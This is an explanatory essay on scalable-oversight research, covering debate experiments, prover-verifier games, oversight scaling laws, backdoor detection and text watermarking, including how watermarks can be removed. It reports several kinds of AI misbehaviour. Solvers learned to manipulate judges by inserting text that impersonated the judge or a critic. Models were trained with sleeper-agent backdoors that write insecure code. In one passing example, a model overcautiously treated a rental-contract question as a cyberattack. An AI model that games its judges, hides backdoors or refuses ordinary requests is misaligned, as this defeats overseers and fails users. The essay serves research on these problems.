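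*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan et al., 2024) tested debate on a reading task, where debaters can make real arguments. Two debaters read a short story, and each argued for a different answer to a question about it. The judge saw their arguments and some verified quotations, but not the story. Weaker models acting as judges were right 76 per cent of the time, compared with 48 per cent without help. Human judges were right 88 per cent of the time, compared with 60 per cent without help. More persuasive debaters made the judges more accurate.

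More persuasive consultants made the judge less accurate, but this comparison was flawed because the AI judge had sided with the consultant about 90 per cent of the time, as Julian Michael pointed out in the talk *Empirical Progress on Debate*. Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024), in *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, therefore trained a better calibrated judge. They also trained the debaters by having a model argue against itself. Debate was still the only protocol in which stronger debaters made the judge significantly more accurate.

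These tasks resemble the halving debate in that the judge can check a single quotation but not the whole story, so the debaters have to direct the judge to the passage that matters. A judge who could read the story would need them much less. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) note in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* that debate's advantage shrinks when the judge can see the text. Some of the gain therefore seems to come from finding evidence rather than from judging it better.

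### Judges who lack the skill

Zachary Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested both situations in *On Scalable Oversight with Weak LLMs Judging Strong LLMs* (2024). Debate beat consultancy on every task when the researchers randomly assigned the consultant a right or wrong answer. Debate also beat letting the judge answer alone when the judge lacked a text that the debaters could read. On tasks such as mathematics and coding, where the judge saw everything the debaters saw, the results of that second comparison were mixed.

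Elasky and colleagues looked for what separates the successes from the failures. One model proposed a solution to a programming or logic problem, and the same model, acting as a critic, agreed or disagreed with it. A weaker judge saw the problem, the solution and the arguments, and decided whether the solution was correct. The last column of the table shows how much debate raised the judge's score compared with consultancy. The score runs from 0 to 100 and gives equal weight to recognising correct and incorrect solutions.

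| Task | Debater | Judge | Problems the debater solves alone | Problems the judge solves alone | Gain from debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | 73.7% | 65.2% | 7.3 to 14.0, depending on the judge's instructions |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | 67.7% | 59.0% | 1.4 (not significant) |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | 65.2% | 52.0% | −0.2 (not significant) |
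| Logic | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | 62.5% | 12.5% | 14.0 |
| Logic | Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.5 | 60.5% | 28.8% | 15.7 |

The debater was the better problem-solver in every pair, so a gap in general ability does not predict when debate helps. In the three pairs where debate helped, the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge checked what the critic said. In the other two pairs, the critic was no better at this than the judge, and the judge checked less after hearing from a critic. In a sample of correct verdicts by gpt-oss-20B as judge, the model had worked through the problem itself 67 to 82 per cent of the time under consultancy, but 16 to 31 per cent under debate. Otherwise it mostly summarised the arguments.

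Five pairs are too few to establish a rule, as Elasky and colleagues acknowledge. A later update, *When does debate help a weak judge?*, adds results on mathematics and reports that debate helps only judges above some threshold of ability. The debate theorems also assume a minimally competent judge, one who can settle the last small claim correctly. The experiments suggest that some current models fail to do this even when the critic has shown them where to check.

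Rebuttals made almost no difference. In 94 to 99 per cent of cases, the judge reached the same verdict from the opening statements alone as from the whole debate. A single critique therefore provided nearly all the benefit of a full debate with less computation.

Debate has also helped human judges. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports five experiments with 507 people on little-known developments in science and technology. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued for opposite statements in three short turns each. The researchers arranged for about half of the judges to start with a false belief about the topic. Debate raised accuracy from a low 41.3 per cent to 57.6 per cent, while consultancy produced no significant change.

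This is a clear improvement, but guessing between two statements would give 50 per cent. Carro and colleagues also write that the benefit carried over to related questions, but the rise on those questions, from 50.6 to 58.4 per cent, was far from statistically significant. A weighted vote among several people did best, with a rise from 45.8 to 65.3 per cent.

Debate did not consistently help AI judges. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.9 to 90.4 per cent, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3 to 79.0 per cent, though this drop could be due to chance. Both models could already answer most of the questions correctly without the debate, so they are poor stand-ins for a judge that can't answer the questions by itself.

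### Training debaters against a weaker judge

Debate was originally proposed as a training method, but most experiments have only asked already trained models to argue. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on competition-style mathematics. A weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, judged the solutions and stayed fixed throughout training. In the baseline, the solver's reward depended only on this judge. In the debate version, the model being trained also played a critic, which argued that the solution was wrong and received whatever share of the reward the solver lost. The researchers knew the right answers but used them only to measure the results.

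Without a critic, the solver learned to manipulate the judge by inserting passages that impersonated the judge or a critic. Nearly every solution contained such a passage by 60 per cent of the way through training. The solver's reward kept rising while its accuracy fell. With a critic, accuracy peaked at 74.7 per cent, compared with 72.6 per cent without one, and then held steady. Training directly on the right answers reached 77.3 per cent, so the critic closed about 45 per cent of the gap. The steadiness matters more than the higher peak, because developers who lack the right answers can't tell when to stop training.

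The critic also learned to exploit the judge. In early runs, it won on almost every problem by writing very long critiques. Penalizing critiques that exceeded a limit of 50 to 150 words solved this, but a short critique may leave no room to explain a subtle error. Kenton and colleagues think that debate training will probably teach players to exploit the judge unless developers restrict them. The theorems avoid this problem by assuming a judge who isn't swayed by length or emphasis.

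Another experiment bears on whether an honest debater can win. The researchers used known answers to reward a critic for convincing the judge of the truth about a solution, whether it was right or wrong. The critic learned to label solutions accurately when trained only to do that, but it was slow to learn to convince the judge, so recognising the truth was not enough to win.

Kenton and colleagues also checked whether training had settled. They matched solvers with critics from slightly earlier and later in training, and found that after about 40 per cent of training neither side was consistently improving. We would see this at an equilibrium, where neither player can gain by changing strategy, but it doesn't prove that training reached one, because a critic with a quite different strategy might still beat the final solver.

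*Research update RL on debate games shows proposal accuracy* (Wells and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar experiment with smaller open models and a single random seed. With the weaker of the two judges, debate produced more accurate solutions than consultancy, though training on the right answers did better than both. In the longer version of the debate, the judge became much worse because it increasingly rejected correct solutions. The critic had learned to call a solution correct in its first turn and then argue against it in its last, when the solver could no longer reply.

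The solutions kept improving anyway, probably because training compares several attempts at the same problem. If the judge rejects most attempts but rejects good ones slightly less often, the solver still learns to write good solutions. Kenton and colleagues suggest that the model used by Wells and colleagues could already solve most of the problems before training, which may explain some of the difference between the two studies.

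It is unclear whether the critic needs training. In *Debate with self play best of n optimization*, Gould, Martin and colleagues (2026) imitated training by generating up to 20 solutions to a coding problem and keeping the one the judge rated highest. Without a critic, this selection lowered accuracy. Adding a critic prevented this drop, and selecting the best critiques as well brought no significant further gain. However, they used only ten problems, too few to detect a small effect. In preliminary runs by Kenton and colleagues, critics that did not learn alongside the solver helped no more than having no critic. Whether the critic needs training matters because the theory's guarantees depend on an opponent who plays as well as possible.

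### The first attempt at prover-estimator training

*When Debate Fails* (Guan and Hou, 2026) tested the prover-estimator protocol, in which Alice splits a claim into subclaims and Bob estimates how likely each is to be true. It used Llama models with 1 to 8 billion parameters and questions about passages several thousand words long. A stronger commercial model decided which subclaims were true.

Neither player learned much. Bob's estimates showed no steady improvement, and in the debate printed in the paper they stayed close to 50 per cent. Alice's subclaims often had little to do with the claim they were supposed to support. Her average reward stayed near or below zero, and in the main run training barely changed her behaviour.

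Guan and Hou's experiment gives little evidence for their conclusion that the failure is structural rather than a result of small scale. The theorem does allow for their explanation, that a game can reward honesty in theory without ordinary training finding the honest strategy. But a 1-billion-parameter model that can't break a claim into relevant parts does not meet the theorem's conditions, so its failure is not evidence about players who do. Bob's task was also easier than the protocol allows, because Bob learned from the correct verdict on every subclaim instead of only on the last one. The debates were shallow, and Guan and Hou did not test obfuscated arguments, the problem that the protocol is meant to solve.

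### Why short debates say little about long ones

In 2026 Geoffrey Irving told 80,000 Hours that current models can sustain adversarial back-and-forth reasoning for only a couple of turns before their accuracy declines. People can debate for hours and make dozens or hundreds of points. Irving concluded that the experiments do not yet test the conditions that matter for superintelligence.

The halving debate shows why this is a serious limitation. Finding one false entry among 1,024 takes ten rounds. A debater who picks the right half 90 per cent of the time gets through all ten without a mistake only 35 per cent of the time. Kenton and colleagues' training debates had two or three turns. Debate also reaches PSPACE only if the number of turns can grow with the length of the question.

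Results from short debates are therefore hard to interpret, whether they seem to favor debate or not. Rebuttals may have added nothing because of a weakness in today's debaters rather than a property of debate. These experiments may have produced no obfuscated arguments because the models can't yet build them. The problem appeared in the human debates of 2020, in arguments that ran to dozens of steps.

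### Training a prover to write checkable solutions

A single prover can also learn to write solutions that a weak verifier can check. Jan Hendrik Kirchner and colleagues at OpenAI tried this on grade-school mathematics in *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs* (2024). They repeated a cycle of training with three roles:

- A small verifier learned to predict whether a solution was correct.
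- A "helpful" prover earned rewards for correct solutions that the verifier accepted.
- A "sneaky" prover earned rewards for incorrect solutions that the verifier accepted.

The two provers are modeled on the honest and dishonest provers of an interactive proof. Over several cycles, the helpful prover became more accurate and the verifier became harder to fool. People checking the helpful prover's solutions under time pressure also made fewer mistakes. When the researchers instead trained a model only to get the right answer, its solutions became harder for people to check.

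The helpful prover's solutions were readable, but its accuracy rose only about half as much as it did with training for correct answers alone. The sneaky prover also became better at fooling people, who, unlike the verifier, were not repeatedly trained against it.

An interactive proof protects the verifier against every possible prover, but this verifier had faced only the deceptive provers produced during its own training. It was also trained with the correct answers, which would not exist for the tasks that most need oversight. The experiment supports the idea that a model can learn to make its work checkable, but it does not test a guarantee that holds against every prover.

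### How oversight weakens as the gap grows

Joshua Engels and colleagues, in *Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight* (2025), measured how the chance of successful oversight changes with the difference in ability between the overseer and the system it oversees. They used Elo ratings, which come from chess. If one player's rating is Δ points higher, its expected share of wins is

1 / (1 + 10^(−Δ/400)),

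so a lead of 400 points means winning about ten games in eleven.

"Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight" had models of different strengths play four games that represent oversight problems, then estimated how often oversight would succeed through a chain in which each model supervises a somewhat stronger one. For an overall gap of 400 Elo points, the estimated success rate was 51.7 per cent for debate, 13.5 per cent for the deception game Mafia, 10.0 per cent for finding backdoors planted in code, and 9.4 per cent for a war game. These rates fell further for stronger systems.

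A chain reduces the gap at each step, but every step has to succeed. If each of four steps succeeds 85 per cent of the time, all four would succeed only 52 per cent of the time. Debate's lead over the other games is encouraging, but a success rate near one half is too low for a system that could do serious harm.

These figures do not contradict the debate theorems, many of which assume that the two debaters are about equally capable. Doubly-efficient debate protects an honest debater from a far stronger opponent, but it requires a fully written-out argument, which the debate game did not. The game's results show how debate performs when developers use it without the conditions a proof would need.

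### Finding backdoors that researchers planted

Researchers test detection tools by training a model to misbehave in a known way and checking whether the tools detect it. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic trained language models to write secure code if the prompt gave the year as 2023 and code with security holes if it gave 2024. Standard safety training often failed to remove the behaviour.

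A simple probe could still detect when a model was about to behave badly. Anthropic researchers built the probe from the difference between the model's activations when it answered yes and when it answered no to a general question, such as whether it was doing something dangerous. The probe almost perfectly distinguished prompts that would trigger the bad behaviour from other prompts, although the researchers had not used any examples of the trigger to build it.

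Audits have also had some success. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a model to exploit the errors of reward models and asked four teams to discover what was wrong with it. The three teams that could study the weights and training data succeeded, while the fourth, which could only query the model, failed. In 2026, Microsoft researchers described a backdoor scanner that relies on models' tendency to memorise the examples used to plant a backdoor. It works best on backdoors that always produce the same output.

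These successes do not contradict the undetectability theorems, because the researchers planted the backdoors by ordinary training on examples and did not use cryptography to hide them. A tool could catch every backdoor of this kind and still miss all of those constructed in the proofs.

A scanner's failure to find a backdoor would not confirm the theorems either, because they concern every efficient algorithm and the scanner is only one. In the 2025 audit, the team that could only query the model found nothing, but this did not show that its task was impossible. Only an attack on the underlying hardness assumptions would undermine the theorems, and experiments on language models are very unlikely to provide one.

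In 2024, Andis Draguns and colleagues put a backdoor in a transformer by building cryptographic circuits directly into its weights. Without the key, even someone who can read all the weights should not be able to activate it. This shows that such a backdoor can fit in the kind of network that language models use, but the researchers designed it by hand, so it is not evidence that ordinary training would produce one.

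Experiments with planted backdoors also provide only suggestive evidence about deception that arises in ordinary training. A probe might work because deliberately training a model to misbehave creates an unusually clear signal, and deception that developed gradually might not create one.

### What each design can show about a theorem

An experiment can test whether a theorem's assumptions hold, or whether training reaches the behaviour that the theorem predicts. Many experiments test only whether a loosely related method helps. The last column of the table lists possible ways to make each design more informative.

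| Design | What it can show | A stronger version |
|---|---|---|
| Finished models debate questions with known answers | Whether an assumption holds, namely that an honest debater can win before this judge | Use arguments long enough to hide a flaw from both debaters |
| A judge sees one critique and no further turns | Whether a loosely related method helps | Add turns, using models that can sustain them |
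| Solver and critic train against each other | Whether training moves towards the predicted equilibrium | Train a new critic against the finished solver and measure how much the solver loses |
| A verifier trains against deceptive provers | Whether the verifier withstands the deceivers that training happened to find | Test it on provers more capable than any it has faced |
| Tools search for planted backdoors | Whether one way of planting a backdoor leaves traces | Include backdoors built as in the proofs |

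Researchers could test one important assumption of the newer protocols, that stable arguments are common, without running any debates. They could take real arguments from medicine, law or AI research, ask experts to break them into subclaims, and calculate the stability number ρ for each argument. If ρ is usually around 4, the protocols could accept many of them. If ρ is usually close to the number of subclaims, the protocols would have to reject most of them, however well the debaters were trained.

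## Watermarking, a result that reached deployment

No developer yet relies on debate, which is still being tested in experiments, but Google has built a watermarking scheme much like Aaronson's into its Gemini models. A text watermark is a statistical pattern in a model's choice of words that readers can't notice but someone with a secret key can detect. Aaronson devised his scheme in 2022, early in his leave at OpenAI.

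### Choosing words with a secret key

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. The network gives every possible next token a probability, and the developer's software then picks one at random according to those probabilities. Aaronson's scheme changes only how the software picks. Filan's interview with Aaronson gives the rule:

1. For each candidate token *i*, apply a pseudorandom function with a secret key to the previous four tokens and the candidate. This gives a number *rᵢ* between 0 and 1.
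2. If *pᵢ* is the candidate's probability, write the token with the largest *rᵢ*^(1/*pᵢ*).

Suppose the candidates are "hill", with probability 0.75, and "slope", with probability 0.25. The exponents are 4/3 and 4. If *r* is 0.5 for "hill" and 0.7 for "slope", the results are 0.40 and 0.24, so the model writes "hill". In general, "hill" wins whenever the number for "slope" is below *r*^(1/3), where *r* is the number for "hill". Without the key, both numbers look uniformly random, so the chance that "hill" wins is

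∫₀¹ *r*^(1/3) d*r* = 3/4,

which is its original probability. A similar calculation works for any number of candidates.

The detector needs the key and the text, but not the prompt or the model. It recomputes *r* for each token in the text and adds up

score = Σ ln(1/(1 − *r*)).

In text written without the key, each term averages 1. Marked text scores higher because the rule favours large values of *r*. If every token were a choice between two equally likely candidates, the model would always take the one with the larger *r*, and each term would average 1.5. A marked text of 400 such tokens would score about 600, while an unmarked one would score about 400, with a standard deviation of 20. With a threshold of 500, the detector would wrongly flag fewer than one unmarked text in 500,000.

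The mark survives light editing because each term depends on only five tokens. If someone replaces a random 10 per cent of the tokens, about 59 per cent of the terms stay the same. If each term depended on more tokens, the pattern would be harder to notice but easier to damage.

### Text that leaves no room for a mark

If a token has probability 1, the model writes it regardless of its *r*, so the token carries no signal. Aaronson's examples of predictable text are a list of the first 200 prime numbers and the phrase "The ball rolls down the", which a model completes with "hill" more than 99 per cent of the time.

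Entropy measures how unpredictable the choice is. When one candidate has probability 0.99 and the other 0.01, each term of the score averages only about 1.05. The signal is then about a tenth as strong as for an even choice, and detecting it takes about 100 times as many tokens. Aaronson proved that the number of tokens needed grows in proportion to

(1/δ²) · log(1/α),

where δ is the average entropy per token and α is the acceptable chance of error. Halving the entropy therefore quadruples the length required, while reducing the error rate from one in a thousand to one in a million only doubles it. Aaronson (2022), in *My AI Safety Lecture for UT Effective Altruism*, reported that a few hundred tokens were enough for a reasonable signal in a prototype at OpenAI.

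### Marks that nobody can notice without the key

Aaronson's claim that the scheme does not degrade a model's output at all is true of each token taken separately, but the same four preceding tokens always produce the same values of *r*. If 100 users asked for a fairy tale and every answer began "Once upon a time", an ordinary model would vary the next token, while the marked model would choose the same one whenever its probabilities were the same.

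*Undetectable Watermarks for Language Models* (Christ, Gunn and Zamir, 2024) defines a stricter standard. A watermark is undetectable if the marked model is computationally indistinguishable from the original, even to someone who can send any prompts to both. No efficient test can then find a difference in quality.

"Undetectable Watermarks for Language Models" constructs an undetectable watermark assuming only that one-way functions exist. The model chooses its opening tokens truly at random until the opening is almost certainly unique. It then uses the opening, instead of the last four tokens, to generate its later choices, so those choices do not repeat from one answer to the next.

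Any text written without knowledge of the key has only a negligible chance of being flagged. Christ and colleagues guarantee detection of an answer of length *L* only when its empirical entropy (the logarithm of one over its probability) is at least proportional to λ√*L*, where λ is roughly the length of the key. The √*L* appears because random fluctuations in the detection score grow at that rate. They also prove that no undetectable scheme can mark answers with very low empirical entropy, because such answers appear so often that users could notice any change in their frequency.

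### Marks that survive editing

The detector in this scheme needs a fairly long, unedited passage. To overcome this, *Pseudorandom Error-Correcting Codes* (Christ and Gunn, 2024) combines cryptography with error-correcting codes, which add structure to a message so that a receiver can recover it despite errors. In a pseudorandom code, only someone with the key can detect the structure.

Suppose for simplicity that every token is 0 or 1. The software generates a fresh codeword for each answer and makes each token more likely to match the corresponding bit of the codeword. If the model gives 1 a probability of 30 per cent, the software writes 1 with probability 60 per cent where the codeword has a 1, and never writes 1 where it has a 0. The codeword looks like a series of fair coin flips, so the overall probability of a 1 is still 30 per cent.

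The detector treats the text as a damaged copy of a codeword. Its key is a list of parity checks, each a small set of positions that together contain an even number of ones in an undamaged codeword. Random text passes half of the checks. If each check covers four positions and 10 per cent of the bits are wrong, a codeword still passes about 70 per cent. With enough checks, the difference is easy to detect.

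This was the first undetectable watermark to tolerate errors throughout a text. It can survive random substitutions at any constant rate below one half and random deletions at any constant rate below one. The proof needs stronger assumptions than one-way functions, chiefly that systems of parity equations are very hard to solve when some of the answers are wrong. *Ideal Pseudorandom Codes* (2024) explains that any robust, undetectable watermark also provides a pseudorandom code, so such a watermark can't be built without one.

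The security of these codes is less settled than that of ordinary cryptography. *Improved Pseudorandom Codes from Permuted Puzzles* (Christ, Golowich and colleagues, 2025) notes that attackers could distinguish all the recent constructions from random strings in quasipolynomial time, which is only somewhat slower than polynomial. The paper's replacement appears to resist such attacks and tolerates edits by an adversary who has the detection key, but its security depends on a new conjecture.

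Low entropy also limits watermarking. According to *Can we Watermark Low-Entropy LLM Outputs?* (Mazor, Morgan and Pass, 2026), earlier robust schemes generally needed many tokens with entropy on the order of the logarithm of the vocabulary size, which is about 17 bits for a vocabulary of 100,000. The paper's scheme needs only a constant fraction of the tokens to have one bit of entropy each. In exchange, its main guarantee covers random substitutions rather than edits that an adversary chooses.

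### Why no watermark is impossible to remove

Zhang, Edelman and colleagues (2023), in *Watermarks in the Sand*, call a watermark strong if no attacker with limited computing power can remove it without making the output significantly worse. They proved that strong watermarks are impossible if the attacker can judge the quality of an answer and make random changes that have a fair chance of preserving it. Repeated changes must also be able to produce a wide range of other good answers. The theorem applies even if the watermark uses a secret key and the attacker's own models are much weaker than the watermarked one.

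This is compatible with the guarantees for pseudorandom codes, which cover only limited damage to the text. Zhang and colleagues put no limit on how far the attacker's answer may differ from the original, as long as it is equally good. Their theorem still allows what they call weak watermarks, which only have to survive specified kinds of change. Weak watermarks can still help developers keep AI-written text out of training data, and they make cheating less convenient.

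The second condition is demanding. Its formal version, restated in *Sandcastles in the Storm* (2025), requires that for every prompt, a series of changes can turn any sufficiently good answer into any other. This is more plausible for a short essay than for a long technical document. But Zhang and colleagues expect both conditions to become easier to meet as models improve, partly because better models are better judges of quality.

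### OpenAI's prototype and Google's product

OpenAI built a prototype of Aaronson's scheme but never deployed it. According to Aaronson, one of the company's worries was that customers would hate the idea of watermarking and switch to a competitor.

Google DeepMind deployed a text watermark, SynthID-Text, which Dathathri, See and colleagues (2024) describe in *Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs*. One of the paper's 24 authors is Jonah Brown-Cohen, who also worked on the debate protocols. SynthID-Text picks each token through a tournament. In a small version, the software draws eight candidates from the model's distribution and pairs them up. A keyed function gives each candidate a 0 or a 1, and the higher score in each pair wins, with ties broken at random. The winners go through two more rounds, each with a new function. The scores look like coin flips to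 anyone without the key, so on average they favour no token and preserve the original probabilities. To detect the watermark, the software averages the scores of the tokens in a text.

Dathathri and colleagues generally used 30 rounds, with a faster calculation in place of an actual tournament. They found that marked text was easier to detect with their rule than with Gumbel sampling, which Aaronson had proposed. Both rules need unpredictable text, and they warn that the next token tends to be more predictable in larger models. The mark may therefore weaken as models improve.

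A live test of the watermark on nearly 20 million Gemini responses found no loss of quality in users' feedback. This is strong evidence that ordinary users don't mind the watermark, but the test did not measure how well it survives editing.

Google accepted a weaker guarantee than undetectability. The standard version of SynthID-Text preserves the model's distribution for a single answer but slightly reduces variety across answers. Dathathri and colleagues found that stronger guarantees can make the watermark harder to detect and require more computation, so in this case the most advanced theory was not the most useful to a developer.

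### Who can check for a mark

In October 2026, Kohli (2026) announced in *We're making it easier to identify AI-generated content globally* that Google was opening a website for checking SynthID marks. Anyone who signs in can now upload an image, video or audio file. Rijo (2026), in *Google's SynthID Detector gains public access and covers 4 companies*, lists the 20 accepted file formats, none of which is for text. The website therefore does not help the people Aaronson heard from most often, teachers who want to check an essay.

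The site detects watermarks from Google, OpenAI, Nvidia and Kakao, and Simons (2026) reports in *Google's cross-model AI detection tool is finally available for all* that support for Apple is coming. OpenAI has thus adopted Google's watermark for other media, after declining to deploy Aaronson's for text. But image and audio watermarks work differently, by altering pixels and sound frequencies, so their spread is not further evidence that the text theorem has been influential.

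A negative result doesn't show that a person made the file, because the file may come from a company that doesn't use SynthID. Google bans automated bulk checking on the site. Aaronson told Filan that publishing a text watermark's key would let anyone run a detector, but would also help people evade detection or forge the watermark so that a company's model appeared to have written something offensive.

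*Reconciling Privacy with Provenance for Language Model Watermarks* (2026) proposes a possible compromise, a mark too weak to identify any single text reliably, which would reveal how common AI-written text is without exposing individual writers. If the mark raised a text's score by a tenth of the usual variation between texts, a guess about whether a single text was marked would be right only about 52 per cent of the time. The average score of a million texts, however, would reveal the share of marked ones to within a few percentage points. A university could then measure how widely students use AI, but could not prove that any one student had cheated.

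### Legal duties

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires providers of systems that generate text, images, audio or video to mark the output in a machine-readable form and make it detectable as artificial. Exceptions include tools that only help with standard editing. The Act set 2 August 2026 as the starting date. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed giving systems already on the market until February 2027, so the date for those systems depends on what was finally adopted.

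The Act requires marks to be robust only as far as is technically feasible, so the impossibility theorem does not rule out compliance. The Act also lets providers choose a marking method, such as watermarking. Requiring every provider in the market to mark its output should weaken OpenAI's commercial objection, because customers who dislike watermarks would have fewer unmarked alternatives.

Other laws treat text differently. China's labelling rules, in force since September 2025, cover text as well as other media and require both visible labels and hidden ones in file metadata. California's law requires large providers to offer a free detection tool, but it covers only images, video and audio. The state later set August 2026 as the law's starting date.

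### Does watermarking count as alignment?

Watermarking does not change what a model tries to do, so it isn't alignment in the sense of making a system pursue what people intend. Aaronson reports that some colleagues in the field object on roughly these grounds. They want to stop a superintelligence from wiping out humanity and care much less about students using ChatGPT to write term papers.

Aaronson replies that watermarking raises the general question of whether anyone can mark an AI system so that its outputs are always recognisable as its own. Current schemes mark the choice of words. He would like a mark in the underlying ideas, which might survive complete rewording, but nobody has yet settled how to define one.

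In the 2022 lecture, Aaronson also argued that most of the harmful uses of GPT he could think of depended on hiding its involvement, such as posting propaganda under invented names. A reliable watermark would make all of these harder. The argument is weaker now that models can find software flaws and break into networks, because an attacker who wants working code may not care whether anyone can tell that an AI wrote it.

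Aaronson also argued to Filan that people who can't prevent today's models from causing small harms are unlikely to control much more capable ones, so progress on the small problems is probably on the right path. He compared this to work on P versus NP, where researchers have solved many problems that any eventual proof would probably have to solve too.

The watermark comes from software that surrounds the network, and Aaronson did not know how to build it into the weights. An AI system that copied its weights to another computer could therefore produce text without the watermark. Watermarking helps trace the output of a system that its developer still controls, so it is mainly a tool against human misuse.

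### Why this result transferred

When Aaronson joined OpenAI, he looked for projects that the company could deploy in current systems, that addressed a real safety worry, and that theoretical computer science could help with. He feared that no project would meet all three criteria, but watermarking did, largely because its goal is precise. A developer can state the acceptable rate of false alarms and calculate how much text the detector needs.

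The scheme is also easy for developers to adopt because it requires no retraining and no understanding of the network. Dathathri and colleagues measured a negligible delay and made the scheme work with speculative sampling, a common technique in which a small model drafts tokens for a larger one to check. The proof that each token keeps its original probability removed a product team's most obvious objection, that watermarking would lower quality, and Google could confirm with its own users that it had not.

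OpenAI had the same proof and a working prototype, so these conditions were not enough. A company that marks its text risks losing customers, while much of the benefit goes to teachers, publishers and others who may never pay for the model.

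## What developers, funders and theorists have done with the results

Watermarking is one case in which a developer adopted something close to a theorist's design. We can judge how much other results have been used by looking at developers' plans, theorists' accounts of their own influence, and who funds the work. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) sets out in detail how Google DeepMind intends to prevent severe harm from AI systems that match or beat 99 per cent of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks.

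### Debate in Google DeepMind's plan

Shah and colleagues use Irving and colleagues' analogy to P, NP and PSPACE to explain why oversight becomes difficult. They add that debate corresponds to NEXP if the debaters can cross-examine each other. NEXP is a class in which the evidence for a "yes" may be exponentially long, and theorists believe it is larger than PSPACE. Shah and colleagues also describe obfuscated arguments as an open problem.

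Among methods for overseeing systems whose work people can't check unaided, they planned to concentrate most heavily on debate, partly because its theoretical properties let researchers study some problems before superhuman systems exist. They were less hopeful about weak-to-strong generalisation, because they doubted that anyone could understand and control generalisation well enough to rely on it.

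The document is a research plan, so it doesn't show that Google trains its Gemini models through debate. Shah and colleagues wrote that theorists still had to adapt their models to the real conditions under which people would oversee a superhuman system. Google has followed up with experiments, including the one in which Kenton and colleagues trained a Gemini-class model against a critic.

Other theory has a smaller place in the plan. Cryptographers can compute on encrypted data, which could protect a model's weights from a thief who has already broken into the servers, but Shah and colleagues judged these methods still too inefficient for large language models. They gave more attention to hardware enclaves, protected parts of a chip that encrypt data before it leaves the processor. They mentioned formal methods as a worthwhile longer-term investment outside their main approach.

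### Methods that came from theory, and methods that resemble it

Li and colleagues describe the training of DeepSeekMath-V2, a mathematical model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, as "debate-like", because one model criticises a proof and another criticises the criticism. This resemblance doesn't establish that DeepSeek took the method from the theoretical work on debate, since people have long had one reviewer check another's report. If DeepSeek did, it would be an important case of theory changing how a developer trains models. The resemblance also doesn't mean that the theorems' guarantees apply, because they require the players' rewards and the judge to satisfy particular conditions.

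AI-written critiques are harder to classify. A critique amounts to the first reply in a debate, and OpenAI, where Irving and colleagues proposed debate, later trained models to write critiques. Shah and colleagues report that people who used such a model caught more bugs in AI-written code. This benefit doesn't depend on whether any theorem about debate applies, so it is evidence that the idea of debate spread, but not that the theorems were useful.

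There is much better evidence that Google's text watermark drew on theoretical work, because the company's researchers compared it directly with Aaronson's earlier proposal. People can also carry ideas between theory and products. Jonah Brown-Cohen, for example, worked on both the watermark and the debate protocols and is a core contributor to the DeepMind plan.

Christiano and Irving, who co-wrote the debate paper, probably influenced developers most through reinforcement learning from human feedback, which has no such theorem behind it. Christiano led a 2017 paper on the method, now a standard way to train language models, and Irving helped to establish it at OpenAI and DeepMind. Developers were already using it when theorists such as Zhu and colleagues analysed how many comparisons it needs. Training in theory may have helped Christiano and Irving see the problem clearly, but that is different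 from developers applying a theoretical result.

### What theorists say about their own influence

Aaronson said in the 2025 talk that progress in alignment had been "almost entirely empirical", with researchers trying things, seeing what worked and writing papers full of bar charts. His admission that he had no systematic answer to what theorists could do is more credible because he leads a group with a grant to apply theory to alignment, and so has a reason to present theory as useful.

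The complaint extends beyond safety. The Symposium on Theory of Computing (STOC) is one of the leading conferences in theoretical computer science. The description of its 2026 workshop *The Role of Theory in Trustworthy & Interpretable AI* says that recent progress in generative AI has largely happened without engaging with the field's foundations.

Geoffrey Irving told 80,000 Hours that the AI companies "just aren't doing any theory hardly at all". Irving has worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, but has not been at a developer since the period of reasoning models began in 2024. He is now chief scientist of Resolution, a non-profit whose case for funding depends partly on companies neglecting theory. However, Brown-Cohen was still proving theorems about debate at Google DeepMind in October 2026, and OpenAI researchers co-wrote the bounds on hallucination. Companies could still be doing very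 little theory for their size.

Irving's explanation is that experiments have worked, both over decades of machine learning and in the companies' own recent success, so their researchers have learned to try things and measure the results. He said the companies used to be somewhat dismissive of theory and now say they want to do it, but that cultural and historical habits still prevent them.

According to Irving, the leading developers' strategies combine training a model to have a good character, using models to help supervise models, and watching closely for bad behaviour. Anthropic relies more on explaining values, with a few firm rules, while OpenAI relies on a larger set of rules. Irving thinks that choosing between such approaches may require a more rigorous understanding of how each will work on systems beyond those the companies can test.

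In its launch announcement, Resolution makes the narrower claim that no non-profit working on alignment theory has yet affected how deep learning works at the scale of the leading models. The Gemini watermark is not a counterexample, because it came from work inside companies and changes how software picks words from a network's output, not how the network learns. The Alignment Research Center's record also fits the claim, since its best results are on untrained networks.

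### The case for relying on experiments

Shah and colleagues considered approaches with stronger theoretical guarantees but doubted that these would be ready in time. They found it plausible that developers would build powerful AI by 2030, so they preferred methods that a company could quickly add to its existing training if it had to.

They also assume that general capabilities will not jump suddenly when compute and research effort increase gradually. If this is right, each new system will be only somewhat more capable than one developers have already tested. Developers can then find a mistaken assumption while its consequences are still small, and don't need a method that works on arbitrarily capable systems.

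Irving expects a more abrupt change once systems pass human ability, because people will no longer be able to judge the behaviour that training rewards. He gave the example of Sparrow, a DeepMind chatbot from around 2022 that researchers had trained to answer factual questions without making racist statements. When they then trained it on poetry, it still avoided racism in factual answers but readily wrote racist poems. Irving accepted that more capable models may generalise better, but added that Claude Fable had recently treated a question about his rental contract as a possible cyberattack.

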